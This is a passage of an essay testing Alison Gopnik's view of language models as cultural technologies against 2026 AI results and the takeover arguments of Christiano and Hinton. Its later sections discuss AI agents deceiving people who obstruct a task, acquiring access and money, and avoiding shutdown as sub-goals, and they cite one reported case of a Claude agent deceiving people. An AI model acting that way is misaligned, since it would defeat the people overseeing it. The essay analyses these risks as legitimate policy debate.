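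Gopnik said she would be impressed if a model designed experiments that revealed something about the world that the people around it did not know. Cowen answered that models already did this in biology, and she did not address his point. GX-Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 project that used AI agents to design new antibody fragments, though designing a molecule is not quite the same as designing an experiment. Gopnik admitted that nobody yet knew how far the models would get.

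### Training on checkable answers

The best technical reply to Gopnik is that newer training on mathematics and programming can reward solutions that no person ever wrote. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and software scores each attempt 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. One common method compares each score with the average. If 2 attempts out of 16 succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success counts as +0.875 and each failure as −0.125.

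This changes the calculation in the earlier example about the date of a battle, where a model did best by matching the split in its texts. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for the correct year and gives that year probability p, its average reward is p, which is highest when p is 1. This holds even if only a minority of the texts give the correct year.

Training therefore does reward correctness, contrary to what Gopnik told Cowen about the models' objectives. But the checker only compares an answer with a key, runs some code or verifies a proof, without testing the answer against the world. It can also reward a right answer that the model reached by bad reasoning.

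Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, allowed for this in a 2023 paper. They wrote that some reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards for what they do, might come closer to truth-seeking than language models, although the two they tried were still very limited compared with children. Developers have since combined reinforcement learning with language models. The paper concluded that machines "may need more than" language and images to match a child, and the success of models that also learned from having their answers checked is compatible with that. But their success makes the description of a large model as a summary of human text out of date.

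### Proofs, curves and unfamiliar games

AI systems have since solved much harder problems than those Cowen described. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a valuable hint, and the proof is a less clear case of independent discovery.

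OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication is a better test of Gopnik's claim. It shows that, with the best possible method, doubling the size of two very large square tables of numbers makes multiplying them take about 4.8 times as much work (2 to the power 9/4). With the schoolbook method it takes 8 times as much, and with the best method known before 2026, about 5.2 times. Andreas Maier noted in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, or a factor of 4. A summary of what people had written would have repeated that guess, but the proof shows it was wrong.

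Other results depended more on earlier human work. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its "rank" measures how rich its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. In August 2026, Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31. This took only days, Bischoff reported in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, whereas mathematicians had needed 18 years for their last improvement on the record, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. By late November the record was at least 32. Yet Quanta Magazine pointed out in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) that these searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. This is close to what Gopnik described to Cowen, a human pattern of reasoning applied in a new setting. The curves themselves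 were still new, like the improved programs in the MathWorks contests.

Yiu's remark that AI is not an innovator is therefore wrong if it refers to current models. Gopnik could answer that innovation, as she defines it, comes from contact with a changing world, which a proof does not need. But that definition would also exclude human mathematicians, which would be strange.

Models have also become much better at learning by acting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that by November, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But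 Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026; *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only pass on what others have found out, since nobody tells the player the rules. The games resemble the blicket task, on which Gopnik based much of her case. However, a game's designers already know its rules, and a player can easily try a move and see a clear result. Experiments in the physical world are slower and messier, and often nobody knows in advance which measurements will matter. Neither a proof nor a high score in these games meets the test Gopnik gave Cowen, to learn something about the world that no one knew before.

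## Whether large models are agents, and what follows for takeover scenarios

A system that finds proofs and masters unfamiliar games could still be a tool that does nothing until somebody uses it. Gopnik's doubts about an AI takeover depend on this possibility. She thinks large models can change the world, as print did, without having goals or acting for themselves.

### The golem

Gopnik presents the AI takeover scenario as a modern version of old stories such as the Jewish legend of the golem, in which the Rabbi of Prague brings a clay creature to life and it gets out of control. She used the golem in her 2017 article for *Scientific American*, along with Frankenstein's monster and Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina*, and again in her July 2026 essay for Microsoft. She told Eagleman that such stories are older than the Industrial Revolution and never end well. The John Templeton Foundation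 reported that she told the modern version to an audience of scientists, filmmakers and writers in Los Angeles in March 2026. In it, a superintelligent AI is "a smarter nerd than the smart nerds in Silicon Valley" and therefore takes over the world. She said that this story does not describe what current systems are doing.

That a fear is ancient does not make it groundless. People also told stories about flying long before there were aeroplanes. Gopnik's case is stronger as an argument in four steps:

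1. A takeover requires an agent with goals of its own.
2. Large models are cultural technologies, not agents.
3. Scaling will not turn them into agents.
4. Talk of a takeover therefore concerns systems that do not exist yet, and it distracts people from the harm large models can do now.

In *Science*, Farrell and colleagues criticized both optimistic "boomers" and worried "doomers", who in their view promote the same mistaken story about superintelligent agents. They wanted policy to move beyond the fear of a machine takeover and the promise of a perfect assistant for everyone. In March 2025 they could treat future artificial agents as a subject separate from large models. Developers have since built increasingly capable agents out of large models, so the two subjects are now hard to separate.

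### Goals without curiosity

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, argued the opposing case in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series organized by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. As Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026), Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", as humans do today. He said anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

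A week later Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. His figures are one expert's judgement, and other experts could reasonably give very different ones.

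His definition requires systems that pursue goals so well that people cannot stop them. Such systems need not be curious or conscious, or have had a childhood. A chess program has no curiosity about the world and develops no new interests, but it works towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. Gopnik told Eagleman that reinforcement learning had mastered chess and go by pursuing a win, whereas children often just want to find out how things work. She meant this as a limitation of such systems, but the single-minded pursuit of a score is exactly what worries people who fear a takeover. A system with almost any task also has reasons to acquire money and access, and to prevent people from interrupting it, because these help it finish the task.

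Hinton said at the lectures that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. He added that training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Gopnik agrees with him about the training. She told Cowen that it rewards what people like, not what is true, and she uses this to explain why models make false statements. Hinton worries that the same flaw could give a system the wrong goals, which matters more once it can act. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that deceived people who stood in the way of its task.

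### What AI agents can do alone

Developers make an agent out of a language model by putting it in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a list of commands, such as opening a file or running some code. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the updated text to write its next command. This continues until the model outputs that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit on time or cost. The model still produces text, but that text now includes commands that the program carries out to change files and send messages.

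METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how much such agents can do alone. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. On METR's original plot, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

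These lengths are how long a person would need, which may be much longer than the model takes. A success rate of one half is also low for a plan with several steps. A plan with five such steps would succeed about 3 percent of the time, unless the system could notice its failures and try again.

Models do worse when the work requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

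How well METR's figures apply to ordinary work is also disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason to distrust the shortest forecasts for a takeover. It is much weaker support for Gopnik's claim that the models are not agents, because an employee with poor judgement is still an agent.

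### Measuring the systems against Gopnik's definition

For Gopnik, an agent perceives and acts on a changing world. AI agents do this inside computer networks, where other people and programs are also changing things. In her Conversations with Tyler interview, Gopnik repeated a joke that language models are "Derrida's revenge", after the French philosopher, because they turn text into more text without quite touching an external reality. The joke fits a chatbot better than an agent, whose program can crash when the agent makes a mistake. Gopnik's case is stronger for the physical world. She told Cowen in October 2025 that there was a giant gap between large models and robotics, and she had reminded Eagleman of Moravec's paradox, the old observation that machines find it harder to pick up a chess piece than to play chess.

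Her definition also requires an agent to revise its picture of the world from evidence. Current systems can do so during a task, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, but they may not keep what they learn. The numbers inside the model normally stay the same, so it starts the next task without that knowledge unless it has saved notes or its developers use the experience for further training. A two-year-old who bangs an avocado to see what happens, by contrast, still remembers some of what he learned the next morning.

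The systems fall furthest short of Gopnik's definition of an agent in forming new goals. People generally set the task, and the smaller goals a system sets itself along the way, such as finding a missing file, serve that task. By her definition, such a system is therefore a partial agent at most. That is not very reassuring, because a smaller goal could be enough for a takeover. A system might try to gain access to more computers, or avoid being switched off, only because this helps with its assigned task.

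People set the tasks and can stop setting them, which is still some comfort. But they do not choose every means a system uses to reach a goal, just as a manager who demands higher sales may get fraud without asking for it. Training can also give a system tendencies that nobody chose, which is why Christiano and Hinton worry about rewarding high scores.

### Markets, bureaucracies and control

Gopnik's comparison with markets and bureaucracies suggests a different reply. These also have great power without intending anything, and people have learned to live with them. But Farrell and colleagues give examples of such systems missing serious problems. Central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instabilities behind the 2008 financial crisis were building. Market prices may leave out the harm from carbon emissions unless governments step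 in, for instance with a carbon tax.

Nobody had to intend either result, and no individual could simply have switched the system off. If systems without intentions can do this much damage, lacking intentions is weak evidence that a system is safe.

Markets and bureaucracies need people at every step, a safeguard that Christiano's imagined AI systems lack. Traders can stop trading, and officials can refuse an order or go on strike. This safeguard weakens as AI agents take over more of the work. The analogy therefore supports the worry more than it eases it, although it suggests a different kind of takeover from the golem's. People might lose control gradually by handing over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason.

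### What would change her mind

At the Los Angeles talk, Gopnik said she would revise her view if a system could explore "the actual external world" by itself and change what it thought as a result. She said that would be more like the intelligence of a two-year-old. Eagleman had told her the previous year that he expected the next wave of AI to run its own experiments, and had suggested revisiting the question in 2028.

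Read literally, her condition is not very demanding. In 2009 Ross King and his colleagues described Adam, a laboratory robot that proposed which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and ran experiments to test its proposals. But people had chosen Adam's subject and supplied its equipment, and Gopnik presumably has in mind the breadth of a two-year-old, who will investigate anything within reach. A language model in charge of an automated laboratory could come closer to that breadth than Adam, because it could draw on knowledge from many fields and follow up a surprising result in any of them.

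Gopnik's condition is a reasonable test of whether a machine learns as a child does, but it is a poor warning sign for a takeover. Adam explored the external world and posed no threat. A system that could break into computers, copy itself and pay people to act for it might be very dangerous without handling a physical object.

### The harms Gopnik would put first

Gopnik is more concerned about problems that earlier cultural technologies also caused. Cheap printing in the late eighteenth century spread Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* and Enlightenment ideas, but it also spread misinformation. Citing the historian Robert Darnton, she told Eagleman that most of the pamphlets in France at the time were libel, lies and soft pornography. She describes "let them eat cake", which Marie Antoinette never said, as a meme from that underground press. Language models likewise pass on prejudice and falsehood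 along with everything else people have written.

Models might also make culture more uniform, because they do best with what is common in their training data. Farrell and colleagues compare this with the sociologist Max Weber's fear that bureaucracies and markets would make life deadeningly uniform. The philosopher John Stuart Mill hoped trade would instead introduce people to other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues suggest that having several models with different perspectives debate one another might preserve some variety.

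Another conflict is between the people who create information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but each earns more if the other gets less. Gopnik told Eagleman that copyright offers limited help because it protects an author's actual words, and a model can learn from a book without reproducing them. Eagleman mentioned a proposal to pay creators a few pennies whenever their work contributes to an answer, but he pointed out that authors, too, remix what they have read and heard. Gopnik replied that their books would not be worth reading if they only summarized earlier ones.

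They disagreed about concentrated ownership as well. Gopnik saw a real danger in a few big companies controlling the technology. Eagleman expected the technology to spread as it became cheaper, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained a model for $6 million. Gopnik answered that DeepSeek seemed to have taken advantage of expensive training that other companies had already done.

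Gopnik's main remedy is regulation through legislation, which she calls boring but straightforward. She pointed out in Los Angeles that even opening a hot-dog stand means dealing with all sorts of regulations. Print eventually got editors, peer review and libel laws, and markets got deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission. For AI, the Templeton report lists rules on liability for misinformation, a share of the economic benefits for creators, and action on the power of the few companies that control the infrastructure.

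Gopnik's best example is electricity. In 1900, running wires that could start a fire through wooden houses might have sounded mad, and many houses did burn down. The building code made it safe, and Gopnik considers that thick book of rules as important as the invention of electricity. People could learn from the fires and improve the code, as they can with problems such as misinformation, where they can see what has gone wrong. The example is a poor model for a takeover, because afterwards nobody would be able to correct the rules.

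### Raising an artificial agent

In her November 2025 lecture at Berkeley, Gopnik argued that machines that really did have human-like intelligence would have to develop over time in the care of others, as children do. She told Cowen that caregivers give resources to people who lack them, so that those people can accomplish their own goals. She also thinks that good care makes children turn out more varied. Independent goals and variety are attractive in a family, but they are awkward aims for the developers of a powerful machine, who want to know in advance what it will do.

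Hinton reversed the roles, comparing human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. Parents can bring up a child partly because they know more and have more power for many years. Caregivers would have little time to raise a machine that overtook them within weeks, and its owners could copy it thousands of times, along with any mistakes in its upbringing.

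Gopnik's research raises a related difficulty. She told Eagleman that she and her colleagues had been considering reinforcement learning systems that try to gain information or become more effective, instead of trying to get a high score. Such a system would learn more like a child does, but a machine that seeks more influence over its surroundings also sounds more like the kind Christiano fears.

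### Whether talk of takeover is a distraction

Several people at the Los Angeles event told the foundation's reporter that Gopnik might be underestimating the risks of AI in life-and-death decisions. The US military's use of AI to help plan attacks had been in the news that week. Gopnik said she did not mean to minimize the stakes, but the golem story "is actually a distraction from the real worries".

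This is partly a claim about how people divide their attention, and neither Gopnik nor her co-authors gave much evidence for it. Concern about a takeover might take time away from other problems, but it might also make legislators more willing to regulate AI. Some measures would help with both kinds of risk. For example, inspectors who examine a model before release could check both whether it libels people and whether it deceives its supervisors. Liability law would help less with a takeover, because courts might no longer be able to award damages afterward.

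The two concerns conflict over who should have access to the technology. Gopnik wants people to be able to use it outside the control of a few big companies. Christiano, as Constantin reported, wants AI companies to pause work on better training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, since a rival who stole them could race ahead. Tighter security might reduce that danger but leave the companies with even more power. How much weight to give each concern depends partly on how likely a takeover is, so regulators cannot dismiss that question as a distraction.
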